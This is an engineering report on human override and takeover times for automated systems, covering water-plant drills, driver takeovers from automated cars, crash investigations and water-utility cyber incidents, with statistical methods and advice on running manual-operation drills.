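Fitting a curve to the 15 successes does not solve the problem. If the true median is 25 minutes and σ is 0.7, a curve fitted only to responses within 40 minutes will typically have a median of about 19 minutes and a σ of about 0.5. With these values, the formula gives a failure rate of about 7%. The analyst should record each unfinished run as "longer than 40 minutes" and use a method for censored data, the statistical term for times known only to exceed some value. Such a method uses the exact times of the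 finished runs and, for the others, the fact that they took longer than 40 minutes.

If an operator closes the wrong valve after ten minutes, that should not be recorded as a ten-minute response. The clock should keep running until she takes the correct action or the drill ends.

In one LaSalle drill, six crews decided correctly but their decision times were missing. Weston and colleagues plotted the results twice, once with the median filled in for those six crews and once without them. This is a reasonable check when the crews are known to have succeeded, but filling in the median for a crew that never responded would count a failure as an average success.

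### Where the formula can mislead

The formula gives precise-looking answers far beyond the data. Weston and colleagues worked through an example in which operators had 70 minutes to open a valve that had failed to open automatically. Reaching and opening it could take 15 minutes, leaving 55 for the diagnosis, and their curve put the chance of failing to diagnose the problem in time at 0.0014, or about 1 in 700. The curve was based on 18 measured times, and the 95% confidence limits ran from 0.00004 to 0.047, or from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 21. Someone who saw only the central estimate might decide that the plant needed no further protection, but the upper limit would hardly support that.

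A small change in σ can matter as much as a change in the median. With the on-site median of 12 minutes, a σ of 0.5 gives a failure rate of about 1%, and a σ of 1.0 gives 11%. A handful of drills is too few to distinguish well between these values. The number of runs a works needs belongs in the test plan.

The curve also approaches zero as the time available grows, which implies that every operator would eventually find the right answer. But an operator who has misread the fault may spend the whole 40 minutes on the wrong remedy, and another hour might not help unless a new signal or a colleague changes her mind. For long time windows, analysts should add a separate probability of misdiagnosis that does not shrink with time. The LaSalle method leaves out random, mistaken actions that are completely outside the procedures.

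By contrast, giving recognition and decision a fixed 40 minutes and execution a fixed 5 counts some successes as failures. An operator who decides at minute 41 and sends the command in three minutes would still be in time. Weston and colleagues accept this simplification because its error makes the estimate too pessimistic. A works with enough complete drills can avoid the error by fitting the curve to the whole override latency and using all 45 minutes.

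The times also come from people who knew they were in a drill, and a real fault would surprise them more.

### When too many alarms sound

The waterworks calculation assumes that the operator sees one clear alarm. A serious fault can cause an alarm flood, in which she gets dozens of alarms because one failure upsets many readings, each with its own alarm. The important alarm may still sound on time, so the cue delay does not change, but she needs longer to find it and work out what it means.

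The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion there in July 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. If reading an alarm and deciding whether it mattered took only five seconds, one person would have needed about 23 minutes to get through them all. Two operators splitting the alarms evenly would still have needed more than 11 minutes, which would have left no time to deal with the fault.

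Adding displays may not help if they share a sensor, as the dosing controller and its alarm did. In NRC's example, a reactor uses its pressure signal to calculate how far the water is below boiling point. A faulty signal corrupts both the pressure reading and the calculated one, and they may look normal because they agree. Other changes cause no alarm. For example, a valve may close by itself with no sign except one light going out and another coming on. NRC suggests posting someone at the equipment in such cases, or writing frequent checks of it into the procedure.

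If sorting through a moderate flood of other alarms adds eight minutes to every on-site response at the waterworks, only 32 of the 40 minutes remain for the response that the drills measured. The failure rate then rises from about 4% to 8%. A flood would probably delay some operators far more than others, which would also increase σ. A drill that presents the overdose alarm on its own measures neither effect. The works can get a better measurement by replaying all the alarms from a past disturbance at their original speed, with the overdose alarm somewhere in the middle.

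## Taking over from automation on roads and railways

A driver taking over from an automated car may have only seconds to respond, whereas a plant operator often has minutes. Researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking over, mostly in driving simulators because they cannot stage near-collisions on public roads.

The experiments cover two levels of automation. At Level 2 on the industry's scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away, and the car prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits.

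### How a takeover experiment works

Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator papers and found no common protocol, though many experiments share a pattern. Participants first practise switching between manual and automated driving for a few minutes. The automated drive then begins, and they usually get a distracting task, most often a game. Some researchers reward high scores or ask for as many emails as possible, to keep participants from watching the road instead.

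After a while the car meets something it cannot handle, such as two crashed vehicles blocking its lane. It issues a takeover request as a sound, a message on a display, a vibration or some combination of these. The researchers set the time budget in advance by choosing how far from the obstacle the car issues the request. A common budget is seven seconds, or about 233 metres at 120 km/h.

The simulator records movements of the steering wheel and pedals. Many researchers stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Others accept any input or use a threshold for steering acceleration, so two laboratories can report different times for the same movement. In some experiments the car issues no takeover request, and timing starts when the danger becomes visible.

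### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of these measurements, with 520 average takeover times from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds among the 520 averages. It does not measure how much individual drivers differed, so an engineer who used it in a formula for the slowest drivers would get a meaningless answer.

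To isolate causes, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study. The table gives the average difference for each pair.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
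| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

*Five studies or fewer.

A handheld device delays a takeover so much largely because the driver has to put it down and return her hands to the wheel. That movement can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. A purely visual request works poorly because a driver looking at a game may miss it.

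Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate each factor's effect. In the baseline case, a Level 3 driver doing a visual task on a fixed screen hears a request to take over in an urgent situation, with no other traffic to consider. The model predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds. This rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding the device, and to 3.43 seconds if the situation is not urgent. A situation counts as urgent if a collision is at most about eight seconds away, or if the researchers told participants to react as fast as they could.

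Age had no clear effect, even though some of the studies compared drivers in their twenties with drivers of about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by engaging less in the distracting task.

### Where the newer reviews agree

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, also found that takeover times vary widely with the driver and the situation, and that urgency shortens them. The review takes its overall average of 2.72 seconds from Zhang and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their figure.

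In a separate statistical analysis of 51 studies, summarised by the Greek road safety observatory NRSO, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis also found that requests make takeovers faster and that a longer time budget makes them slower. They estimate that each additional second of time budget lengthens a takeover by only 1.8%, so five more seconds would add less than 0.3 seconds to a three-second takeover.

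The reviews disagree about the effect of traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis associate each step from an empty road to heavy traffic with takeover times about 11% shorter, perhaps because drivers are more alert. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, as did one experiment cited by Liang and colleagues, in which young drivers without a distracting task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis also link urgent requests to longer takeover times, whereas the other two reviews link urgent situations to shorter ones. "Urgent" may mean different things in these studies, since a request can sound urgent while the obstacle is still far away.

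A designer can therefore be fairly confident that adding sound or vibration to a visual takeover request will help. It is unclear from the literature whether surrounding traffic helps or hinders a takeover, so the designer has to test the car in traffic.

### Drivers use the time they get

Drivers take over fastest when they have little choice. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, participants braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and participants took over after an average of 19.8 seconds.

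Drivers can grasp a steering wheel in less than 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain longer takeover times by distinguishing a driver's ability to intervene quickly from her motivation to do so. If the obstacle is far away, she checks the mirrors, adjusts her seat and looks at the traffic before she takes control.

In one study reviewed by Liang and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had a budget of five seconds, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. With 40% more time available, they took 38% longer, but the time left after the takeover still grew from 2.9 to 4.1 seconds. In another study in the review, the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 with eleven, then fell to 3.08 with fifteen, so takeover time does not always increase with the budget.

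On the road, the median response time increases with the time available, but the time-reliability formula treats it as a fixed property of the task. If a manufacturer measures takeovers with a ten-second budget and uses the formula to predict failures at five seconds, the prediction will probably be too pessimistic, because drivers would hurry. A prediction for ten seconds based on measurements at five would be too optimistic. It is safest to measure takeovers with the time budget that the car will actually give.

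### A fast takeover can be a bad one

A driver who has two seconds to take over may brake so hard that the car behind hits her, or swerve into the next lane. In the review by Sekadakis and Yannis, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. Zhang and colleagues point out that urgent situations both produce quick reactions and require hard manoeuvres, so haste may not be the cause of all these effects.

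Researchers therefore also measure the quality of a takeover:

- The shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre tells them how close the car came to the obstacle.
- The greatest forward and sideways acceleration tells them how violent it was.
- The car's position in the lane and the movement of the wheel tell them how steadily she drove afterwards.
- The crash rate gives the share of participants who hit something.
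- Questionnaires and heart-rate measurements cover stress, workload and comfort.

Each indicator of takeover performance can mislead when used alone. For example, a driver can keep the minimum time to collision high by braking abruptly, which looks good in the data even though it is unpleasant or dangerous in traffic. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators and found no accepted standard.

Published studies still focus mainly on how quickly drivers take over. All 36 papers in the review by Soares and colleagues report takeover times, but only nine report the time to collision and only eight report the crash rate. Engineers can therefore use most of this literature to learn when drivers began to act, but much less of it to learn whether the action worked.

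To leave time for the rest of the manoeuvre, Liang and colleagues add a buffer:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

One analysis took the time budgets recommended in ten studies and subtracted the takeover time in each, leaving the buffer after the driver's first input. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, so drivers would need more than twice as long after the first input as before it. The six-second average is a rough guide because the studies used different criteria for a sufficient budget, including safety and comfort. An experiment that tested four buffers, from three to six seconds, found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the limit the researchers had set.

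Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to improve as drivers are given more time, up to a point, and then slowly get worse. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. This is a hypothesis without numbers, and they propose simulator experiments to measure the curve. One study they cite, in which elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15, suggests that the peak may come later for some people.

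### The slowest drivers

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and averages from simulators hide them in several ways.

Some participants never respond. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers leave them out of the average response time, which makes it too low. These runs are censored, like the unfinished night drills at the waterworks, and need to be analysed the same way.

Practice also shortens the times. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through more than one condition, and the second takeover was about one second faster than the first. A car owner might go months between requests and so get less practice. Simulators may instead lengthen the times, because participants know they cannot get hurt and may feel less need to hurry.

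The spread within a single experiment gives some idea of the tail. Liang and colleagues cite a study of older drivers who were reading when the request came. Their average was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds between drivers. If the times follow a lognormal curve:

σ = √ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) = 0.41

Median = 4.33 / e^(0.41² / 2) = 4.0 s

95th percentile = 4.0 × e^(1.645 × 0.41) = 7.8 s

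About 8% of these drivers would take more than seven seconds to first move the wheel or a pedal. The situation was not urgent, however, so some could have reacted faster. The calculation also leaves out sleeping drivers, whose reaction times cannot be predicted from a curve fitted to alert volunteers. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot support a general guideline for a safe time budget.

Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. That is less than half the average in the simulator studies, but the drivers, their tasks and the situations were all different, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the simulator.

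### The ten-second rule

Regulators still have to set numerical limits. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The first version, which took effect in 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

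The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and prescribes what happens next:

1. The car issues the demand. For something it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop before reaching it, even if the driver does nothing. For anything unexpected, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, it must do so on detection.
2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but as a rule it may not stop. It also switches off any film or game on its own displays.
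3. After four seconds at the latest, the car makes the demand more insistent.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It brings itself to a standstill with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². It looks for the safest place to stop, and changes lanes to get there only if the system is capable of it.

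At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins, it stops 19 seconds and 524 metres after the demand. At the original limit of 60 km/h the same sequence takes 14 seconds and 201 metres.

The ten-second rule prevents the car from starting the minimum risk manoeuvre too early when a driver is slow to respond, but it does not guarantee that the driver will always have ten seconds. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may start at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, whether or not the driver has responded.

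It also requires the car to check that the driver can respond. The car must issue a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. She counts as available only if she has shown at least two signs, such as blinking or moving her head, within the last 30 seconds. If she has not, the car warns her, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue the demand.

If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, warn her for another 15 and then wait the prescribed 10. At this pace, the slowest permitted, the minimum risk manoeuvre starts no earlier than 55 seconds after she fell asleep. The automation is driving throughout, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something else goes wrong during it.

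Later amendments have not changed the ten seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, instead lists changes to lane changing and to the system's state after an engine start. The rule may soon apply to fewer new cars, though. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A further amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), would exempt from No. 157 any lane keeping systems approved under the new regulation, which would have to meet that regulation's fallback requirements instead.

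### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator.

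| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software classifies her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and fails to predict that she will cross its path |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It finds that it cannot, and a programmed one-second delay begins |
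| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow down and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard in response to false alarms.

The operator took over 0.18 seconds after the alert, which was far quicker than the fastest average in the 129 studies but did not help. She was presumably reacting to what she saw when she looked up, since nobody responds to a sound that fast.

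The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second. If it could brake at 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, it needed 28 metres to stop:

Stopping distance = 19.7² / (2 × 7) = 28 m

At that speed the car covered 28 metres in 1.4 seconds, so full braking had to begin at least 1.4 seconds before the impact for the car to stop short of her. The operator looked up too late to stop the car in time, although braking at once would have made the collision less severe.

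If the car had alerted the operator when the radar first detected the pedestrian, she would have had 5.6 − 1.4 = 4.2 seconds to look up, understand and brake. Most drivers in the simulator studies took over faster than that. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, so her cue was the pedestrian coming into view, which she missed because she was looking elsewhere.

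### Fort Totten, 2009

Trains need much longer to stop than road vehicles. On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train.

The Metro located its trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through a section of rail and register a train when its wheels interrupt the signal. The NTSB traced the events back five days:

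- On 17 June workers replaced a component of one track circuit. From then on, the circuit failed to detect trains reliably.
- Other trains crossed the section undetected, but their momentum carried them through.
- On the afternoon of 22 June a train came to a stop entirely within the section. To the control system, the track there was empty.
- The system therefore told the following train to keep going at speed.
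- Its operator saw the stationary train and applied the emergency brake, but too late to prevent the collision.

Her only cue was the sight of the train ahead. No alarm in the cab could have helped her, because the automation had not detected anything wrong. The shared sensor at the second waterworks caused the same problem.

Suppose a train runs at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) and brakes at 1.3 m/s². It needs 240 metres and 19 seconds to stop. If a bend hides a stationary train until it is 300 metres away, the operator has 60 metres, or 2.4 seconds, to recognise it and apply the brake. If she first sees it at 200 metres, she will hit it even if she brakes instantly. A car braking at 7 m/s² from the same speed would need only 45 metres.

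A faster operator gains little in such a case, because the settling time takes up almost all the time available. The maintenance staff, however, had five days in which they could have prevented the collision. A test that compared the circuit's signal with the real position of a train would have given them an earlier cue.

### When the person is somewhere else

If a driverless taxi cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers. At Waymo, the largest American operator, the car's software stays in control and may reject the assistant's advice. Connection delay matters much more in remote driving, where a person steers the car over the network.

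A car that waits for an answer is like an automated system that needs an operator's approval. Waiting is harmless if the car has parked at the kerb, but if it has stopped in the middle of a junction, its passengers may be safe while it blocks everyone else, including fire engines.

The override latency now includes a queue. Suppose that ten assistants each need half a minute on average to deal with a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. Queueing theory gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and their durations vary in the usual way:

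| Requests per minute | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| 19 | 50 seconds |
| 25 | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

At 25 requests a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one waits seven and a half minutes. The assistants are working as fast as before, so timing them would not reveal the problem.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused such a surge. About 130,000 customers lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo wrote afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests had created a backlog. Some answers came late, cars stood still in already congested streets,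 and the company suspended its service.

Staffing for an average day cannot prevent this. In the queueing example the requests are independent, but in San Francisco one power cut made many cars send the same request at once. A company can keep assistants in reserve, and it can also reduce the number of requests. After the outage Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. A test of remote assistance should therefore include an event that affects the whole fleet.

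A California law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials electronically mark off an area, for example around a fire. From July 2026, a driverless-car company has two minutes after receiving the officials' message to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The limit does not include the time the cars then take to get out of the way.

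## Water plants and dams: incident records and manual-operation drills

A water utility has two deadlines when its automation fails. The first is for the override, when staff must stop the wrong action, such as an overdose or an open valve, before it does harm. That can take minutes. The second is for the fallback. If the fault has stopped production, staff must get the plant running by hand before the stored water runs out, and they may then have to run it that way for days. A single "response time" for both is useless for planning, because a crew that can stop a pump in two minutes may still not know how to dose by hand.

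The second deadline is easy to estimate:

Time until storage runs out = usable storage / demand

A town with 600 cubic metres of usable water in its tower and a demand of 50 cubic metres an hour has 12 hours of supply. If residents use a quarter less, it has 16.

### Oldsmar, February 2021

Oldsmar is a city of nearly 15,000 people in Florida. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office reported in *21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) that on 5 February an operator there watched a remote user raise the dose of sodium hydroxide (caustic soda). The session began at 1:30 p.m. and lasted three to five minutes. The setpoint, which is the controller's target value, rose from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Good Morning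 America quotes the sheriff as saying that the user left the system and the operator "immediately" restored the setpoint.

The sheriff added that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system. FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago* repeats this figure. City manager Al Braithwaite said alarms would have alerted staff to the change in acidity in time, even if nobody had seen the new setpoint.

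In March 2023 Braithwaite, who had since left the job, gave a different account, calling the episode a non-event and saying that investigators had come to assume that the employee who reported it had also caused it. "The good news was he fixed it in two minutes," he said, as quoted in ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*. The FBI told CyberScoop only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, according to *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had suggested early on that somebody might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and left the old zeros at the end. The sheriff's case was still open in 2023.

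The two minutes at Oldsmar are the only figure for override latency in these accounts, and how to interpret them depends on who changed the setpoint. If an outsider changed it, the operator recognised the problem, decided what to do and acted within two minutes, helped by already looking at the right screen. If the operator mistyped the value himself, he had little to recognise and may have spent most of the two minutes correcting it. Engineers therefore cannot use Oldsmar as evidence of how fast an operator notices somebody else's change.

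Someone had also logged in remotely and briefly at 8 a.m. Counting that session as the cue would raise the latency to five and a half hours, but supervisors regularly logged in that way, so the operator could not have known from it that anything was wrong.

The 24 to 36 hours are also uncertain. If they are an average, the fastest water might arrive after only about seven hours, using the factor of 0.3 from the invented caustic soda example. That would still have been ample time for a two-minute correction.

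A rough calculation shows how much depended on somebody noticing quickly. Suppose the pump could really have delivered 111 times the normal dose, and the overdosed water had mixed evenly with a full day's output. Two minutes is 1/720 of a day, so:

Average dose = 100 × (1 + 110/720) = 115 parts per million

After four hours at the wrong setting, the same formula gives about 1,900.

### Bremanger, April 2025

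On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, releasing 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped the attack, according to Adomaitis and Fouché (2025), in *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*. The Russian embassy called the accusation unfounded.

The extra water was harmless. WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) puts it at 497 litres a second above the required minimum flow, or about 7,200 cubic metres over four hours, in a riverbed that could carry 20,000 litres a second. The valve could not have flooded the valley however long it stayed open, so the operators had no deadline for closing it. A four-hour delay would have been far too long at the second waterworks, where overdosed water can reach customers after 54 minutes.

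It is unclear how the four hours divide into stages. If an instrument showed the higher flow from the start but nobody looked at it, the cue delay was close to zero, recognition took four hours, and an alarm on the existing reading might have been enough. If no instrument showed it, the four hours were cue delay, and the dam needed a new sensor. The end point is also slightly uncertain, because WaterISAC says the valve ran for four hours before anyone detected it, while Adomaitis and Fouché count the four hours until the attack was over.

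| Stage | Oldsmar | Bremanger |
|---|---|---|
| Cue delay | Close to zero, if the operator saw the change as it happened | Between zero and about 4 hours |
| Recognition and decision | Unknown separately; all of the override latency was about 2 minutes in the later account | Unknown |
| Execution | Unknown separately | Unknown |
| Settling time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time to safe override | Unknown, but probably minutes | About 4 hours, plus any settling time |
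| Time available | 24 to 36 hours, by the sheriff's estimate | No limit from flooding |

The dam's owner noticed the problem on 7 April and told the authorities on 10 April, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025). That three-day delay affects how soon other dams can be warned, but it is not part of the override time.

### Thirteen hours in front of a frozen screen

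A fault can stay hidden for even longer without any attacker. *Back to Basics* (Trygar, 2022), a training webinar for Florida utilities, describes a real wastewater plant under the invented name Zulu City. At about 5 p.m., a circuit board failed in the plant's SCADA system, the computers staff use to monitor and control the equipment. The three control-room monitors froze on their last image, which showed everything working. The controllers that ran the equipment stopped receiving input, and all the equipment shut down.

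The evening operator drove around the site but skipped his walk-through, and the night operator skipped hers. At 6 a.m. a trainee arrived and asked why the plant smelled so bad and was so quiet.

The time and date on the monitors had frozen with the rest of the display. Anyone who checked them against a watch could have known within minutes that the data was old, so by the definition used here the cue came almost at once and recognition took nearly 13 hours. An analyst who considered the frozen clock too subtle to be a cue would count that time as cue delay instead. Either way, a display that stops updating needs an alarm that does not depend on the failed computer. Regular rounds would limit the delay too: if operators had walked the plant every two hours, somebody would have noticed the silence by about 7 p.m.

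The plant needed more than three days to resume producing water fit for reuse. The crew could have restarted the equipment much sooner, but restarting pumps does not immediately restore treatment. Trygar got this account from the plant's managers, and the times are rounded.

### Minot and Minnesota, 2026

On 14 March 2026, ransomware disabled the SCADA system at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, which serves about 80,000 people. According to the National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026), operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours while they removed the compromised software, and replacing the server took more than two weeks. The attack did not affect the water's supply or quality.

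Both figures describe the fallback. Staff had to do without automatic readings for 16 hours, or two eight-hour shifts, and a repair can take two weeks. Neither figure shows how soon after the failure someone reached the first gauge, which another utility would need to know for its override budget.

On 26 and 27 July 2026 a coordinated attack hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that the attack disabled the controls in Braham and shut down the well and treatment plant until operators restored service, while Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept running with manual procedures. Some communities had little water in storage, so they asked residents to conserve it, according to the National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026).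 These communities faced the second deadline. Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) reports that other states also reported attacks and that some utilities issued boil-water notices.

WaterWorld concludes that most of the affected utilities could continue by hand, but neither WaterWorld nor the National Law Review reports how long any town took to switch to manual operation. Readers therefore can't tell a utility that switched in ten minutes from one whose staff reached the last pump an hour before the tower ran dry.

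### How to run a manual-operation drill

In a manual-operation drill, staff run part of the plant without its automation while someone times them. Trygar advises utilities to start with tabletop discussions and limited scenarios, and to avoid shutting down the whole SCADA system at first. Operators who have used SCADA for years may not know what manual operation involves, so he suggests inviting older colleagues who do.

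It is sensible for a utility to limit its first drill to one dosing pump and the tank behind it. Before the drill, the utility should decide what would end it, such as a chlorine reading outside a set range, and put someone at the pump who can restore normal operation. Otherwise the drill could send badly treated water to customers.

The drill should begin with a cue rather than an instruction to switch to manual. A tabletop package from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) contains a good one, in which the water smells of chemicals and a hand test finds far too much chlorine, but every screen looks normal. A trainer can hand the operator a slip with the test result and start the clock.

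Utilities should run drills with only as many staff as work the smallest shift. CISA's package includes the question of who authorises the change to manual procedures, and the operator should have to reach that person during the drill. If the supervisor takes 20 minutes to call back, the utility may decide to let the operator stop a pump without approval.

Next comes dosing by hand. The operator turns the pump's switch from "auto" to "hand", which Trygar says should connect directly to the pump's relay and not pass through the controller, since the controller may be what has failed. She then has to set the feed rate herself:

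Feed rate = flow × dose

An operator treating 400 cubic metres of water an hour at a dose of 10 grams per cubic metre needs 4 kilograms of chemical an hour. If the flow falls to 300 cubic metres at night and nobody adjusts the pump, the dose rises to 13.3 grams, a third too much. Trygar therefore recommends recording the plant's settings at several flow rates while it is running well, and keeping them on paper in more than one place. He also wants staff to be able to read tank levels without the screens. A pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank is enough, since each pound per square inch corresponds to 2.31 feet of water.

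Sampling often lengthens a manual override from minutes to hours. Suppose water takes 20 minutes to flow from the dosing point to the sampling tap, and the test takes another five. A sample taken straight after an adjustment shows the old dose, so the operator has to wait 25 minutes to learn whether she got it right. If she needs three attempts, it takes her 75 minutes to confirm that the water is acceptable. The drill should test whether staff know where to sample, which test to do and how long to wait.

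Drills should be equally realistic about communication. CISA tells operators to assume that telephone and internet connections will be unreliable in a conflict, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A crew that coordinates valve operations by mobile phone should do at least part of the drill by radio or by carrying messages on foot.

The drill also includes returning to automatic control. The controller may still hold the wrong setpoint, so staff should first compare its settings with the paper record and its sensor readings with hand samples. They should then return the pumps to automatic one at a time, with somebody staying at the switch, and wait until water dosed by the controller has reached the sampling tap before moving to the next pump.

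An observer should write down at least five times:

- when the cue appeared
- when the operator stopped the wrong action
- when somebody was controlling the process by hand
- when the first acceptable sample came back
- when the plant was safely back on automatic

The override latency is the interval between the first two times. The plant went without proven treatment from the second time to the fourth, and stored water has to meet demand for that long.

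### What exercise reports usually record

Water utilities' exercises often don't measure the time to safe override. CISA's exercise package compresses a 51-day scenario into two 60-minute discussions. Note-takers record what participants say and whether it conforms to the plans. One question is how long the utility can keep its critical systems running by hand, which participants can only estimate in a discussion.

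In *Safeguarding Our Water*, Dowker (2025) draws on long experience of running exercises for utilities and governments. He wants evaluators to choose a few performance indicators beforehand and to judge how well plans and procedures support the response, not how well individuals perform. This is a reasonable way to improve a plan, and it protects staff from blame. But unless one of the indicators is a time, the after-action report will consist of judgements such as "communication needs improvement", which nobody can compare with an override budget.

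Accounts of real events can also omit how long the operator took, as one by Trygar does. He contrasts Zulu City with a town he calls X-Ray, where lightning badly damaged the water plant's electrical switchgear and SCADA system. The newest and youngest operator, alone on shift, kept up the pressure and all the chemical feeds by following the written procedures, and said afterwards how easy they were to follow. This is good evidence that clear procedures can help an inexperienced operator manage a failure, though it is a single case that Trygar chose to make the point.

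### What CI Fortify asks operators to rehearse

CI Fortify is a government programme that began in Australia and that CISA launched in the United States in May 2026. It asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to disconnect their vital control systems from all other networks, and to rebuild those systems if an attacker damages them anyway. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA as recommending "practicing the replacement of systems or the transition to manual" in case isolation fails. The law firm Crowell, in *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, takes this to mean tabletop exercises and drills as well as written plans.

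In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published detailed guidance on isolation with CISA and other partners. Operators should write a graduated plan and define in advance what triggers each step. The example, for a fictitious electricity company, has five:

1. Cut off staff who work on the control systems from outside.
2. Cut off remote access from within the company's own sites.
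3. Disconnect the control systems from the office network.
4. Disconnect less important links to other control systems and to other utilities.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The agency recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one may miss a dependency that several share. For instance, a plant may find that its control computers get the time or their passwords from a server in the office. Staff should keep a printed copy of the plan.

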